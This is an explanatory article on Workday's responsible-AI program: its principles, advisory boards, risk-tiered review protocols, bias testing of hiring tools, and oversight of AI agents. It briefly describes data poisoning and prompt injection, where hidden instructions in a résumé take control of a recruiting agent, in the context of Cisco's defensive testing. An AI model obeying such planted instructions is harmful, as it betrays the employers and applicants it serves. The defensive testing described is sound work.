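# Workday's responsible-AI program, its principles and its Responsible AI Advisory Board

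## What is Workday's responsible-AI program, and where did it come from?

Workday is an American company whose software employers use to manage staff, payroll, accounts and hiring. Some of its products use AI to rate job applicants. Its responsible-AI (RAI) program consists of the rules, staff and reviews with which it tries to keep its AI fair, explainable, safe and lawful. The program grew out of ethical principles that Workday published in May 2019. Its head, Kelly Trindel, previously worked at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from Workday's own publications.

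Workday (2026) reported in May that it had more than 11,500 customer organisations, including over 65% of the Fortune 500, and more than 80 million users under contract. Its Recruiting Agent supported 14 million hiring processes in the three months to April, 44% more than a year earlier. At that scale, a biased rating can harm the same applicant at several employers, whereas a biased recruiter harms only the applicants they review. Four applicants make roughly this claim in a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*. Strydom (2026) reported in November, in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, that the court had not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

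### The hiring tools

Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with the skills in a job posting. According to Workday's *Candidate Skills Match*, a page of its administrator guide last updated in June 2023, the software extracts skills from the résumé, the application form and the posting, adds any that the applicant or recruiter typed in, and calculates how similar the applicant's skills are to the posting's. Required skills count for more. The recruiter sees the result as strong, good, fair or low. The calculation ignores how recently an applicant acquired a skill, how long they used it, and their total years of work. If the application is not in English or contains too little skills data, the software cannot compute a match and displays either "Unable to Score" or "Low", so a "Low" does not always mean a poor match.

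Workday gained two more tools, Spotlight and Fetch, when it acquired the recruiting-software company HiredScore in April 2024. Spotlight grades résumés against the job description. According to Workday's *HiredScore Grades*, an A means the candidate meets or exceeds the basic requirements, and a D means the candidate does not meet them. Workday recommends the grades to recruiters as the most efficient way to screen, though it says someone with a C or a D might still be a great fit. Fetch searches for people to fill an open job, including candidates the employer rejected for earlier openings, as DeRose (2024) reported for the trade publication HR Brew. Workday says the recruiter can then send them a prefilled email with a link to the vacancy.

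In Workday's *Trust by Design*, published in January 2026, its chief responsible AI officer says that the company's AI makes no employment decisions and does not automatically reject anyone. Workday's feature list, *HiredScore AI for Recruiting*, includes an option called Candidate Fast Lane, which automatically advances top-rated applicants to the hiring manager's review. Strictly, this is compatible with Workday's position, since advancing one applicant does not reject another. But HiredScore's average client hires fewer than 2% of applicants, by the company's own figure in DeRose's article, so a high rating is a considerable advantage, and the tool can affect who gets the job without rejecting anyone.

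### Disparate impact, and a warning from 2016

US discrimination law calls this kind of harm disparate impact. It occurs when a practice that appears neutral disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The usual first measurement is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of selection, or of favourable scores, divided by the rate of the most favoured group.

Suppose a tool rates 30 of 100 younger applicants "strong" and 20 of 100 older ones. The ratio of the two rates is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67, which is below four-fifths (0.8), the rule of thumb that US enforcement agencies adopted in 1978 for spotting a possible problem. With 100 people in each group, a gap of this size could still be due to chance (a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10). If each group had 1,000 people and the rates were the same, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce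 it. The result can also change depending on whether one counts only "strong" ratings or "strong" and "good" together.

In the same January 2026 statement, Workday says that its recruiting tools are not trained on protected characteristics such as race, age, disability or gender, nor designed to identify them. This is relevant to whether any discrimination was intentional, but it does much less to answer a charge of disparate impact, because other facts about a person can act as proxies for these characteristics.

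Well before joining Workday, Trindel explained how this happens. A research psychologist by training, she had supported the EEOC's systemic investigations since 2010 and, according to EEOC's *Kelly Trindel, PhD* (2016), was chief analyst in its research office when the commission held a public meeting on big data in the workplace on 13 October 2016. Trindel (2016) wrote in *Written Testimony of Kelly Trindel* that developers build such tools by giving an algorithm data on current or former employees, along with a measure of success such as performance ratings or length of stay. The algorithm finds the traits that go with success, and employers then look for applicants who share them. If the firm's past decisions were discriminatory, or it had hired a narrow sort of person, the algorithm's recommendations will repeat the pattern, which Trindel called "a high-tech way of replicating past behavior".

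Her main example was an imaginary Silicon Valley firm that hires for "culture fit" and whose staff are mostly young, single, white or Asian-American men. The successful profile there might be someone who works through the night, prefers free snacks and a happy hour to medical insurance and childcare, and owns neither a house nor a car. That profile would screen out women, older people and applicants of other races without mentioning sex, age or race. She also warned that a model might link late-night social media posts to absenteeism and so mark down people with mood disorders. She objected to treating correlations as reasons. For example, distance from work may predict how long someone stays, but selecting on it affects racial groups differently. An employer would do better to find the cause of the correlation, perhaps the stress of commuting, and offer flexible hours.

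The objection about copying past hires applies to some of Workday's present tools more than others. According to Workday's documentation, Candidate Skills Match compares an applicant with a job posting, not with a profile of earlier employees. The objection about proxies applies more easily, since a list of required skills can also favour one group.

Trindel testified that employers must understand the products they buy, check them for adverse impact, keep evidence that a tool with such an impact validly predicts job performance, and consider whether another procedure would do less harm. They should not simply "trust the math". Trindel also reminded vendors that many of their data scientists might not know employment law. No new rules followed directly, and the law firm Littler (2016) reported that the commission gave no sign of planning guidance or other action. Trindel later organised and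 led an internal EEOC task force on AI, and left in 2018 to work on ethical AI in the private sector.

### The six principles of May 2019

Workday, meanwhile, was adding machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, to its own products. On 8 May 2019 it published "Workday's Commitments to Ethical AI", by its executive Barbara Cosgrove. In that post Workday set out six principles:

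1. *We Put People First.* Workday "always respects fundamental human rights", uses ML to help people make decisions, and gives customers control over how they use its recommendations.
2. *We Care about Our Society.* Workday believes that humans will always be at the centre of work. It focuses on how ML can match talent with opportunity and on helping to prepare a workforce for ML.
3. *We Act Fairly and Respect the Law.* Workday designs its products to "enable compliance" and takes part in debates on regulation. It "strives to identify, address, and mitigate bias" and aims to make its recommendations equitable.
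4. *We Are Transparent and Accountable.* Workday explains to customers how its ML works, what benefits it offers and what data it needs, and gives them a wide choice in how to deploy it.
5. *We Protect Data.* Workday applies its existing Privacy Principles to ML, minimises the data it uses, and follows good practice in looking after that data.
6. *We Deliver Enterprise-Ready ML Technologies.* Workday applies its quality processes, with input from customers, when it develops and releases ML.

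Some of these are firm commitments that somebody could check, such as explaining models to customers, minimising data and leaving customers in control. The promise on human rights is worded as an absolute but includes no test for whether Workday has kept it. The second principle is a belief and a focus, with almost nothing to hold the company to.

The principles are worded least firmly on fairness, the subject of the later lawsuit. This is understandable, since no developer can guarantee equal results from a tool whose output depends on each employer's postings and applicants. But it means that proof of biased ratings would not by itself show that Workday had broken its promise. In the fourth principle, Workday promises explanations to its customers, meaning employers, but promises nothing to job applicants.

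Workday conceded in the same post that "it isn't enough just to have ethics principles". It said it already had mechanisms to review and approve new technologies and new uses of data, and was adopting "ethics-by-design" controls modelled on its privacy work.

### From principles to a program

An article that the World Economic Forum published on 16 January 2020 described those controls more fully. Workday's own version, *8 Ways to Help Ensure Your Company’s AI Is Ethical*, described a Machine Learning Task Force with members from product and engineering, legal, public policy and privacy, and ethics and compliance. Development teams had to answer questions about data collection and transparency for every ML product, and staff assessed bias at checkpoints from the first concept until after release. Workday gave no results from these checks.

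In a white paper sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in August 2021, Workday (2021) restated the six principles and asked lawmakers to require something similar of every AI producer: published principles, a senior leader in charge, a compliance team, procedures against harmful bias, and an impact assessment for each system. Under the proposal, regulators could punish companies that misrepresented their policies, but producers would have a lot of freedom over the details and would at first assess the risk of their own systems.

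Workday then built much of this structure for itself. Trindel had joined its corporate affairs team, where, by Workday's account, she studied emerging AI regulation before establishing the "ML Trust Program". She probably started in late 2021, because UNLEASH's *AI regulation is like the movie Everything Everywhere All At Once* (2023), a trade-press interview from that November, describes her as two years into the post. She was first head of machine learning trust, then head of responsible AI, according to The AI Summit New York's *Kelly Trindel*, and by the time of the interview chief responsible AI officer.

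By 2023 the program had its present name and most of its present parts. That year, in *Responsible AI Governance at Workday*, Rich Sauer, then chief legal officer, described a Responsible AI (RAI) Advisory Board of senior executives, a dedicated team, and "RAI champions" who help their own departments follow the rules. Product managers now had to complete a risk evaluation while a project was still an idea, using a questionnaire that sorts each planned feature by sensitivity. The team had also written development guidelines that drew on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. Sauer's account was more specific than the 2019 post, which had described controls in general terms.

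### Six principles become four

In *Workday's Continued Diligence to Ethical AI and ML Trust*, Trindel replaced the six principles with four, which she introduced as goals that "we aspire to achieve". She wrote it while still head of ML trust, so it dates from between about late 2021 and 2023.

| Principle of 2019 | Successor | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| We Put People First | Amplify Human Potential | Human rights stay; users decide whether to accept a recommendation |
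| We Care about Our Society | Positively Impact Society | Workday adds that it avoids technology for intrusive productivity monitoring |
| We Act Fairly and Respect the Law | Champion Transparency and Fairness | "Respect the Law" goes; a risk-based review that considers bias comes in |
| We Are Transparent and Accountable | Champion Transparency and Fairness | "Accountable" goes; documentation for customers now covers training, testing and monitoring |
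| We Protect Data | Deliver on Our Commitment to Data Privacy and Protection | The promise to minimise data goes; customers control whether AI uses their data |
| We Deliver Enterprise-Ready ML Technologies | None | The aim of tackling "real-world challenges" moves to Positively Impact Society |

Several of the missing elements reappear in the protocols, the standards that a feature must meet according to its risk tier. Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* divides the old concern with quality into separate protocols for efficacy, robustness and maintenance. Customer choice has become "configurability", and accountability is now the stated purpose of a protocol on roles and responsibilities. Legal compliance has no protocol, though Workday says it assesses the program against laws such as the EU's AI Act. This is a sensible direction for a company trying to turn principles into procedure,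 since an engineer can apply a testing standard more easily than a sentence about enterprise readiness.

The four principles are still on Workday's website, but with much less text under each. In Workday's *Responsible AI*, as of October 2026, the third had become "Promote fairness and transparency", followed by a single sentence about a review for "unintended consequences" and ways to manage risk. The line on productivity monitoring and the reference to human rights were gone. Workday has not necessarily abandoned either commitment, since marketing pages are short, and under its current practices Workday still treats a threat to fundamental human rights as a ground for prohibiting a use of AI. Its protocols also include fairness testing, but the shortened principles no longer mention bias.

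## Who runs the program, and what does the Advisory Board decide?

Kelly Trindel, the chief responsible AI officer, runs the program from day to day. Her team reports to Rich Sauer, the chief legal officer, who also chairs the Responsible AI Advisory Board. The Advisory Board reviews the program and advises on hard cases. Workday's board of directors oversees the company's AI as a whole. Workday's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders in May, gives the fullest recent account of this structure.

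### The RAI team and its champions

The RAI team designs and administers the program, trains staff and organises the ethical review of AI features. It also develops new rules and takes them to the Advisory Board for approval, Sauer said in 2023. The team is part of the legal department but includes people with policy, data science and product expertise, according to the notes for a May 2025 interview with Trindel on Kevin Werbach's podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*.

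Workday's accounts of when the team began differ. According to Workday's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the company invested in a dedicated team in 2022 and updated its ethical principles the same year. But in an interview that Workday (2026) published about an ethics award, Sauer said "we started a Responsible AI team" when he arrived six and a half years earlier, which would be around 2019. The 2022 date fits better with Trindel's arrival in about late 2021. Sauer may have been thinking of the earlier Machine Learning Task Force.

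Workday gives no headcount for its responsible AI (RAI) team. According to its 2026 job advertisement for a *Chief Integrity & Compliance Officer*, the person hired would manage about 35 people across compliance, integrity, privacy and responsible AI, so the RAI team must be smaller than that. The new officer would also have other staff answer customers' common questions so that the core RAI team can concentrate on "strategic customer engagements".

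A team this small depends on the RAI champions, who work inside product and technology teams. They guide their colleagues and help the RAI team understand the technical and legal details of what those colleagues are building. TechRadar's *Things are getting a little bit scary*, a 2025 article based on interviews at Workday's Dublin office, reports that the champions sit on all product teams. In its 2026 proxy statement, Workday places them only within "key" teams and does not say how many there are. Champions are well placed to notice problems early, but they may find it awkward to object to a feature their own team wants to release.

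### Who sits on the Advisory Board

In his 2023 post, Sauer listed three other executives on the board: the chief integrity and compliance officer, the chief diversity officer and the chief technology officer. *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, an undated case study Workday supplied to NIST after that framework came out, adds senior leaders from product, technology and public policy. The case study carries a notice that NIST does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach.

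Most of these posts demonstrably still existed in 2026, but some had changed hands:

- Sauer was still chief legal officer and head of corporate affairs in July 2026, according to Workday's *Rich Sauer*, a page on its website.
- Jim Stratton was chief technology officer at the time of the NIST case study. Peter Bailis took the post in May 2025 and left in March 2026 for the AI company Anthropic, a move covered in The Next Web's *Workday’s CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role*. Gabe Monroy succeeded Bailis, according to PYMNTS's *Workday CTO Leaves for Anthropic as AI Tools Pressure Enterprise Software*.
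- Chris Fedrow appears as compliance chief in Workday's *Chief Integrity and Compliance Officer*, an undated author page that was still online in March 2026. Since Workday was advertising the job that year, it is unclear who holds it now.
- Carin Taylor was chief diversity officer in November 2024, according to Workday's *Carin Taylor*. It is unclear whether the post still exists.
- A chief corporate affairs officer, who works under Sauer, leads on public policy, according to Workday's *Public Policy Advocacy Report* (2026).
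- Workday has a president of product and technology, but the case study did not give the titles of the product leaders on the board, so this may not be the same post.

An executive post that still exists in 2026 may not have a seat on the board. In its latest proxy statement, Workday names the chief legal officer, the chief information security officer, a deputy general counsel responsible for products and technology, and "other key cross-functional executives" with expertise in its AI. The compliance, technology and diversity chiefs may be among those others, or they may have left the board. The diversity officer's seat matters most because discrimination is the main allegation against Workday's hiring tools, and that officer was the only member named in 2023 whose main job was inclusion.

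Sauer still appears to chair the board. In techUK's *How Workday has built a governance regime for Responsible AI* (2024), a guest article on the British trade body's website, Workday named its general counsel as chair, and the proxy statement of May 2026 gives the chair to the chief legal officer. In January 2026 Trindel described the board as "managed by me", which probably means that she organises its work and Sauer presides, although Workday has not explained how they divide the job.

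### What the board decides

According to the Workday case study, the board examines each proposed addition to the program and decides whether to approve it. It also gives advice when a new kind of issue comes up, and addresses "edge cases and escalations", meaning cases that the existing rules fit badly and problems that lower-level staff have referred upward.

The only explicit power of approval here is over the program itself. For example, if the RAI team wrote a new standard for bias testing, the board would have to approve it before it became part of the program. If a product team wanted to release a hiring feature that no existing standard covered, the board would advise, but Workday does not say whether the team must take the advice or whether the board can stop the release. To "address" an escalation may well mean to decide it, in which case the board does more than advise.

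Workday's descriptions from 2026 are vaguer. In January, Trindel wrote in the Workday statement that the board meets regularly "to review and guide" the program, "including new capabilities and use cases". According to the May proxy statement, the board advises on novel issues, helps with edge cases and escalations, and guides the RAI team to ensure "scalability and business alignment". Neither text mentions approval. Both are short summaries, so the omission is weak evidence that the board has lost the power to approve, but the clearest statements of that power date from 2024 or earlier.

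Kathy Pham, Workday's vice president of AI, gave TechRadar a broader account. She said a "responsible AI council" of executives from technology, product, diversity and legal discusses "every AI use case that we think about at the high level". This most naturally means that they discuss every use, whereas in the case study they deal with new rules and hard cases. The two accounts are compatible if the executives go through all the planned uses quickly and spend their time on the difficult ones. Pham did not claim that the executives approve each use.

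The written accounts deserve more weight on this point. The program sorts features by risk so that the less sensitive ones need less attention, and it would be odd for the most senior people to examine them all. The TechRadar article also seems to confuse two parts of the program. It describes the council as ambassadors within product teams, a role Sauer had assigned to the champions in almost the same words.

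It is also unclear who makes the final decision in hard cases. In the job advertisement, Workday calls the compliance chief the "Final Escalation Point for Novel and Transformational Issues", including those raised by new technology, and puts responsible AI under that post. The podcast notes also mention "model review boards" but don't identify their members. A proposal for an AI agent that interviews applicants, for example, could go to the Advisory Board as a novel issue or to the compliance chief as a transformational one, and Workday has not said whose decision would stand if they disagreed.

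### The company's directors

The board of directors is a separate body, which shareholders elect to supervise management. Workday says the full board directly oversees AI strategy, both for its products and for its own use, and receives regular updates from executives including Trindel and the president of product and technology. The board's Audit Committee oversees AI risks to privacy and computer security, while its Nominating and Governance Committee covers outside risks such as new regulation. Workday does not expressly assign responsibility for bias in its products to either committee, although the Audit Committee's general remit includes ethical and legal risks.

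The directors have some capacity to ask good questions, since Workday counts six of the eleven as experienced in AI or emerging technology, and the board of directors met 14 times in the year to January 2026. But they leave daily risk management to executives. They presumably hear about the state of the program and serious problems, but seldom about individual features.

Ten of the eleven directors are independent under Nasdaq rules, roughly meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship with the company that would interfere with their judgment. The eleventh, Aneel Bhusri, is co-founder, chief executive and chair. He and his co-founder David Duffield have a voting agreement covering shares with about 69% of the votes, enough to decide who sits on the board. The independent directors can therefore question management from outside, but they probably couldn't oppose the founders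 for long.

### The academic panel with a similar name

Workday has another AI Advisory Board, made up of outside academics. Workday (2025) announced it on 21 January 2025 with five founding members:

- Toby Stuart of the University of California, Berkeley, as chair
- Hamsa Sridhar Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania
- Danielle Li of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- Sendhil Mullainathan, also of MIT
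- Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania

Workday's Responsible AI Advisory Board, a panel of academics, is easy to confuse with its internal board of executives, which Workday had also called the "AI Advisory Board" in the NIST case study. The academics' job is to give advice and do research on AI and work. In the announcement, Athena Karp, general manager of HiredScore, said their work would also inform Workday's products. Neither the announcement nor Workday's page about the panel gives the panel power to approve features or see the results of internal reviews.

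HiredScore had a similar panel, a Science Advisory Board that advised on using AI responsibly in human resources. HiredScore listed Bastani as a member.

Some of the panel's members would be well qualified to examine a hiring tool. Mullainathan, for example, co-wrote the 2020 paper "Algorithms as discrimination detectors". Workday includes it in a selection of members' earlier publications on the panel's page because the panel had no research of its own to show there. In June 2026, some 17 months after the announcement, the page still listed new research as "coming soon".

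### How independent is the program?

Workday's case for independence rests on its reporting lines. The RAI team "operates separately from the frontline teams" that develop the AI, which in Workday's view allows "effective independent oversight". This is a real safeguard, because a product manager with a release date to meet has a reason to play down a risk, and Trindel does not work for that manager. She also briefs the directors, so they need not rely on the product side's account. Insiders are useful on the Advisory Board because they know the products, can see confidential designs, and have the authority to make engineers fix a fault, whereas a panel of outsiders could be ignored.

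In the 2026 interview, Sauer also told Workday's interviewer that customers expect high standards, so "in some ways, it's self-policing". Employers do have reasons to want fair tools, including the risk that applicants will sue them. But applicants are not Workday's customers, so those who receive an unfairly low rating cannot take their business elsewhere, and they may never learn that the rating was low. Market pressure is therefore likely to work better for faults that employers can see, such as poor matches, than for bias that shows up only when someone compares thousands of applicants.

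The main objection is that every known member of the Advisory Board is a Workday employee. Separate reporting lines make the reviewers independent of the developers, but they all work for a company that earns money by selling the features. Much also depends on Sauer, who heads the legal department, oversees the RAI team, and chairs the board to which that team takes its hard cases. He also oversees the corporate affairs staff who lobby governments on AI rules. If Trindel disagreed with Sauer about a feature and took the matter to the Advisory Board, he would be chairing the board that heard it. Her regular updates to the directors are the only published way for her to raise the disagreement without going through him.

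The program is under lawyers, who want to keep the company out of court. That aim could make them stricter than a product department would be, but it also gives them a reason to keep unfavourable findings private, including the results of bias tests.

The published descriptions of the board include no record of its decisions, which would help show how much it restrains the company. Sauer's post, the NIST case study and the proxy statement's account of the program contain no minutes, votes or examples of features that the board refused or sent back. They say the board meets "regularly" but not how often. Companies rarely publish the minutes of internal meetings, and Workday has a fair reason to keep unreleased products secret. It could still report how many cases reached the board each year and how many features the board delayed, changed or stopped, without identifying them.

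## How does Workday review a new AI feature?

Workday reviews each AI feature at least twice, once while staff are building it and again before anyone uses it. At the idea stage, product managers answer a questionnaire that puts the feature in a risk tier, and the tier determines which protocols apply. A tool that helps employers choose whom to hire has to meet more protocols than one that looks for unusual figures in a budget. Workday has published the rules in some detail but very little about how strictly its staff apply them.

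### The questionnaire and the risk tiers

Trindel said in Workday's early 2026 webinar *From Risk to Readiness* that software takes people through the questions and uses their earlier answers to keep the list as short as possible. If the answers indicate low risk, the team can go ahead with few safeguards. Otherwise it has to spend more time documenting the safeguards that apply.

According to Workday, a feature's tier depends on whether it makes predictions about individual workers or sorts them into categories, whether it could affect their economic opportunities, and what kind of AI it uses and in what context. In *Responsible AI Takes Two*, a July 2024 article it has since updated, Workday adds surveillance concerns to these factors and says it designed the evaluation to align with the risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

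Kathy Pham named four tiers in a 2024 interview, Tech Brew's *How Workday evaluates whether AI is up to a task*:

- *Low risk.* Her example was scanning a receipt for an expense report, where a mistake is easy to put right.
- *Medium risk.* Pham gave no example.
- *High risk.* Her example was a feature that deals with someone's performance or pay, where a mistake could affect their livelihood. Workday still builds such features, but adds further engineering, product and privacy practices.
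- *Unacceptable risk.* Workday does not build these. Pham's example was workplace surveillance.

Workday also calls this last category "disallowed" or "Prohibited Risk". It includes intrusive productivity monitoring and biometric surveillance.

The process depends heavily on the product manager's answers. A manager could understate what a feature does, for example by saying it "suggests skills" when recruiters will use it to rank people. If that puts the feature in too low a tier, the team may never run the tests that would have exposed the mistake. Fixed questions make such understatement less likely than a free description would, and the second review gives Workday another chance to catch it. Workday does not say how often its reviewers move a feature to a different tier.

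### The 21 protocols

Workday divides its protocols into five groups:

- *AI responsibility* has three protocols. The team identifies the feature's risks and benefits, settles which departments are responsible for what, and gathers evidence that the feature is useful.
- *Transparency and explainability* also has three. The team explains how the feature works, helps users understand what its outputs mean, and tells them that they are dealing with AI.
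- *Human-centric design and control* has five: human in the loop, alternative procedures, inclusivity (people of different languages, cultures and abilities can use the feature), data exports, and configurability.
- *Testing and monitoring* has five. The team tests for bias, for accuracy, and for whether the feature still works with different inputs and populations. It also sets a schedule for repeating the tests and standards for maintenance.
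- *Privacy and security* has five. They cover the quality of the data, the ability to trace what the system did, control over where the feature is available, a plan for updates, and protection against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt training data.

Workday lists these without matching them to tiers, so outsiders cannot tell which ones a medium-risk feature may skip.

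Most of the protocols come with separate descriptions for development and deployment. The deployment version applies when Workday uses AI in its own business, including AI it has bought. Trindel said in the webinar that Workday built the program for its products first and extended it to its own use of AI later. For 12 of the 21 protocols, the deployer's duty is simply "similar to development". The differences are greater in some of the protocols that matter most for hiring:

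| Protocol | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Design the feature so that people make the final critical decisions and can accept or adjust its output | Similar |
| Alternative procedures | Make another route possible, such as human review, and explain how to set it up | Let the people affected ask for that route |
| Bias testing | Test on synthetic data or aggregate samples of outputs, then record the findings and remedies | Consider using real outputs where available |
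| Data exports | Let customers export relevant data for their own tests | Tell the staff who configure the product how to export its outputs |
| Location exclusion | Let customers control where the feature is available | Similar |

Employers that buy Workday's software are deployers too, but these standards are internal to Workday. In *Responsible AI Takes Two*, Workday advises employers to configure the system, oversee it, and test it for bias on their own data. An applicant who prefers a human reviewer therefore gets that choice only if the employer offers it.

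The advice on local testing is sound, because both of the developer's methods can miss bias. With synthetic data, a tester can change one detail in an artificial record, such as the graduation year, and see whether the rating changes, but this does not show how real applicants fare. Aggregate samples come from real use, but they can combine employers whose results differ. Suppose one employer's tool rates 40% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones "strong", while another employer's figures are reversed. If all the groups are the same size, the combined rate is 30% for both age groups. The impact ratio is then a perfect 1.0, although it is 0.5 at each employer.

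An employer can use data exports to look for this kind of problem, but besides the ratings it needs to know applicants' race, sex or age and have enough applicants in each group. Workday had trouble with both when it had Spotlight tested on its own applicants in March 2026. According to Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, the analysis left out people who had not given their gender or race, and covered only the five job profiles with the most applications. A small employer might have no job with enough applicants to test.

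Location exclusion lets an employer keep a feature out of places where the law restricts it. In its administrator guide, Workday describes a related control, country exclusion, which is unavailable for data from the Talent Opportunity Marketplace that helps suggest opportunities to workers. An employer also couldn't use country exclusion to switch off a hiring tool in just one American state or city.

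### An illustrative example: rating applicants

Suppose Workday plans a feature that compares applications with a job posting and rates each applicant from "strong" to "low". Workday's Candidate Skills Match works similarly.

The feature would probably be high risk because it sorts people into categories that could affect whether they get a job. Trindel said in the webinar that using AI in hiring carries a greater risk to fundamental human rights, though this does not make it wrong. The EU's AI Act also treats recruitment tools as high-risk. Workday would be unlikely to prohibit the feature, since it already sells similar ones.

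Most or all of the 21 protocols would then apply. The team would have to explain the ratings, perhaps by listing the skills that matched. It might write pairs of applications with the same skills but different graduation years, and check that both get the same rating. It would also need to test whether the ratings are accurate, document the results, and schedule repeat tests. The second review would presumably compare this documentation with the protocols before release.

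The employer would still write the posting, choose the required skills, inform applicants, and test the ratings on its own applicants. It would also decide how recruiters use the ratings, which may matter more than anything in the design. If 1,000 people apply and the feature rates 150 of them "strong", a busy recruiter might read only those 150. The software would reject nobody and a person would make every final decision, but no human would have read the other 850 applications. The human-in-the-loop protocol, as Workday describes it, might not prevent this.

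### What customers learn from the AI fact sheets

Workday gives customers an AI fact sheet for each AI tool it offers. Each sheet describes how Workday built, trained and tested the tool, its known limitations, and the steps taken to reduce its risks. Workday says in *Responsible AI you can trust* that the sheets are available to all customers. According to *Workday's AI Features as of February 2025* (2025), a blog post by a Workday user, the sheets are on Workday's Community site and typically have sections on setup, the model, its limitations and responsible AI.

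Job applicants don't receive this information from Workday, which thinks the developer should inform the employer and the employer should notify the people the system evaluates. Workday promises a "descriptive summary" of its own bias testing "where relevant". That summary could be a paragraph with no impact ratios, in which case an employer would know that Workday had tested the tool but not how large any difference between groups was.

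*Self-Service Agent*, an unofficial copy of one fact sheet on a website with no named publisher, gives an idea of how detailed the fact sheets are. The agent answers employees' and managers' questions and can carry out tasks such as requesting time off. It uses Google's Gemini, a large language model (LLM), which Workday does not train further. Workday tests the agent for accuracy, consistency and reliability, partly on synthetic data. The agent works reliably in five languages or variants, but Workday does not guarantee its accuracy in the more than 30 others that Gemini supports.

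The bias section contains no test results. Workday rates the agent as low risk for bias because the agent does not assess people for jobs, pay or other economic opportunities. That rating is reasonable for questions about holidays. But the agent can also help managers conduct performance reviews, and Pham had given performance as an example of high risk. The low rating still makes sense if the agent only files what the manager has written, but if it also drafts the assessment, Workday would have good reason to test whether it describes similar work differently for different groups. The fact sheet leaves customers responsible for their own legal duties to assess, test and document.

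### AI from other companies

Workday uses a separate questionnaire for AI tools it buys. According to its case study for NIST, Workday examines how the supplier developed the tool and how Workday would implement and use it, then compares the answers with its ethics principles and risk priorities. The case study does not include the questions or information on whether Workday has rejected any tools.

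Workday has a Responsible AI badge for partners that sell to its customers. Auditoria.AI, which makes software for finance departments, received one in 2024. According to the company's *Auditoria.AI Certified for the Workday Responsible AI Badge*, it had to show that it met Workday's specifications for ethical AI, privacy and security, fairness, transparency, and quality. Its published statement on fairness mostly describes how it protects data and removes personal details, and includes no comparison between groups. That may be enough for a tool that processes invoices, but it would be weak evidence of fairness for one that rates applicants.

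### From reviewing every output to levels of oversight

In 2023, Sauer wrote that one of Workday's most important guidelines was to "always incorporate human review of any outputs" from the AI it releases. The following year, Pham made the narrower claim that a person or company always makes the final hiring decision.

Workday's position in 2026 is more flexible. *Putting Trust First*, which Workday wrote to launch a framework it developed with the Future of Privacy Forum, endorses the view that "human oversight isn't binary". On this view, organisations should decide, according to risk, which tasks need a person's approval and which can be left to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as making suggestions, "within safe boundaries". AI Magazine (2026) reported in February that Workday divides its agents into two categories. In the first, people make the final decisions where errors have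 financial or legal consequences. Agents in the second monitor and analyse continuously without human oversight.

By October, Workday was marketing agents as "autopilots". Whiting (2026) reported in *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup* that they handle routine work in hiring, payroll and accounting in the background, following the employer's policies, permissions and approvals. One of them, the Talent Acquisition Agent, monitors the queue of candidates and gives recruiters information about them.

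Workday made the change mainly because AI systems can now do more. Earlier rules suited systems that did one well-defined task, such as extracting information from a résumé. Newer systems can schedule interviews and complete long sequences of steps. Workday also says agents reduce clicks and handoffs between people. Most of that benefit would disappear if someone had to approve each step. Approving every step could also be less safe, because people who have to approve hundreds of trivial actions a day may stop reading them and miss an important one.

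The objection is that this weakens a simple rule. In 2023 one could ask whether a person reviewed the outputs of any Workday feature. Now one also has to ask who decided that a task was safe to leave to an agent, and whether they were right. Workday says people still make consequential decisions such as hiring, but many smaller steps lead up to a hiring decision, and each may look low-risk on its own. An agent that summarises candidates can leave out someone's best qualification, and one that schedules interviews can offer the last places to the wrong people.

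The old rule may never have been as strict as it sounded. To "incorporate" human review can mean giving people the chance to check an output, and it is unlikely that anyone checked every scanned receipt. Still, the published standard is now weaker for tasks that someone has classified as low-risk. In October 2026, Workday still promised "humans at the helm of all decisions" in *Innovate with integrity* on its website. That is true of its autopilots only if setting an agent's policies in advance counts as being at the helm.

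### Agent System of Record and Agent Passport

ERP Today's *Workday Is Testing How Much Enterprise AI Should Be Allowed to Do* argues that employers must decide for themselves which agents can only recommend, which can act after approval, and which can finish low-risk tasks alone. Workday offers two products to help employers keep control.

Agent System of Record is a register of an employer's agents, including those from other companies. In its administrator guide, Workday (2026) explains that each entry lists what the agent can do and which tools it may use. An agent can work in "ambient" mode, under its own permissions, or in "delegate" mode, under those of the worker it is acting for. In delegate mode, an agent helping a recruiter could not open payroll records that the recruiter cannot see. Workday has also agreed to buy C1.ai, whose technology would let it also control agents' access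 to other companies' systems. Whiting reported that Workday expected to complete the deal by the end of January 2027.

Agent Passport records how an AI agent performed in tests before going into use, and then monitors it. Workday (2026) announced the product in June, and it was in early access by October. Workday defines broad areas of trust, such as protection against attacks and human oversight, and within them sets specific checks tied to public standards. An outside partner runs the tests and signs the results. The first partner is Cisco, whose tests include checks for leaks of employee data, unsafe outputs and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions (in a résumé, for instance) take control of the agent. Once the agent is running, Agent Passport can block an action or route it elsewhere, and the employer can restrict or stop the agent.

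No public evidence shows that the RAI team sets these tests. Workday's announcement does not mention the team, and the Workday executive quoted there works on the AI platform. The team may have helped define the area on human oversight, but the tests Workday lists are mainly about security, and none compares results between groups of people. An agent could therefore pass them all and still rate older applicants lower. *Workday Puts a Passport Desk in Front of HR Agents* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that a passport has to cover more than a security scan because a recruiting agent's action can become part of an employment record.

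Workday's own agents should still go through the RAI review, including bias testing where their tier requires it. For another company's agent, an employer would have to rely on the partner badge, if the agent has one, or run its own tests. Workday argues that it brought in Cisco because customers should not have to accept a "safe" label from the vendor that built the agent. The same argument applies to bias, but Workday's published bias-testing protocol does not require an outside tester.

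## What have outsiders been able to check?

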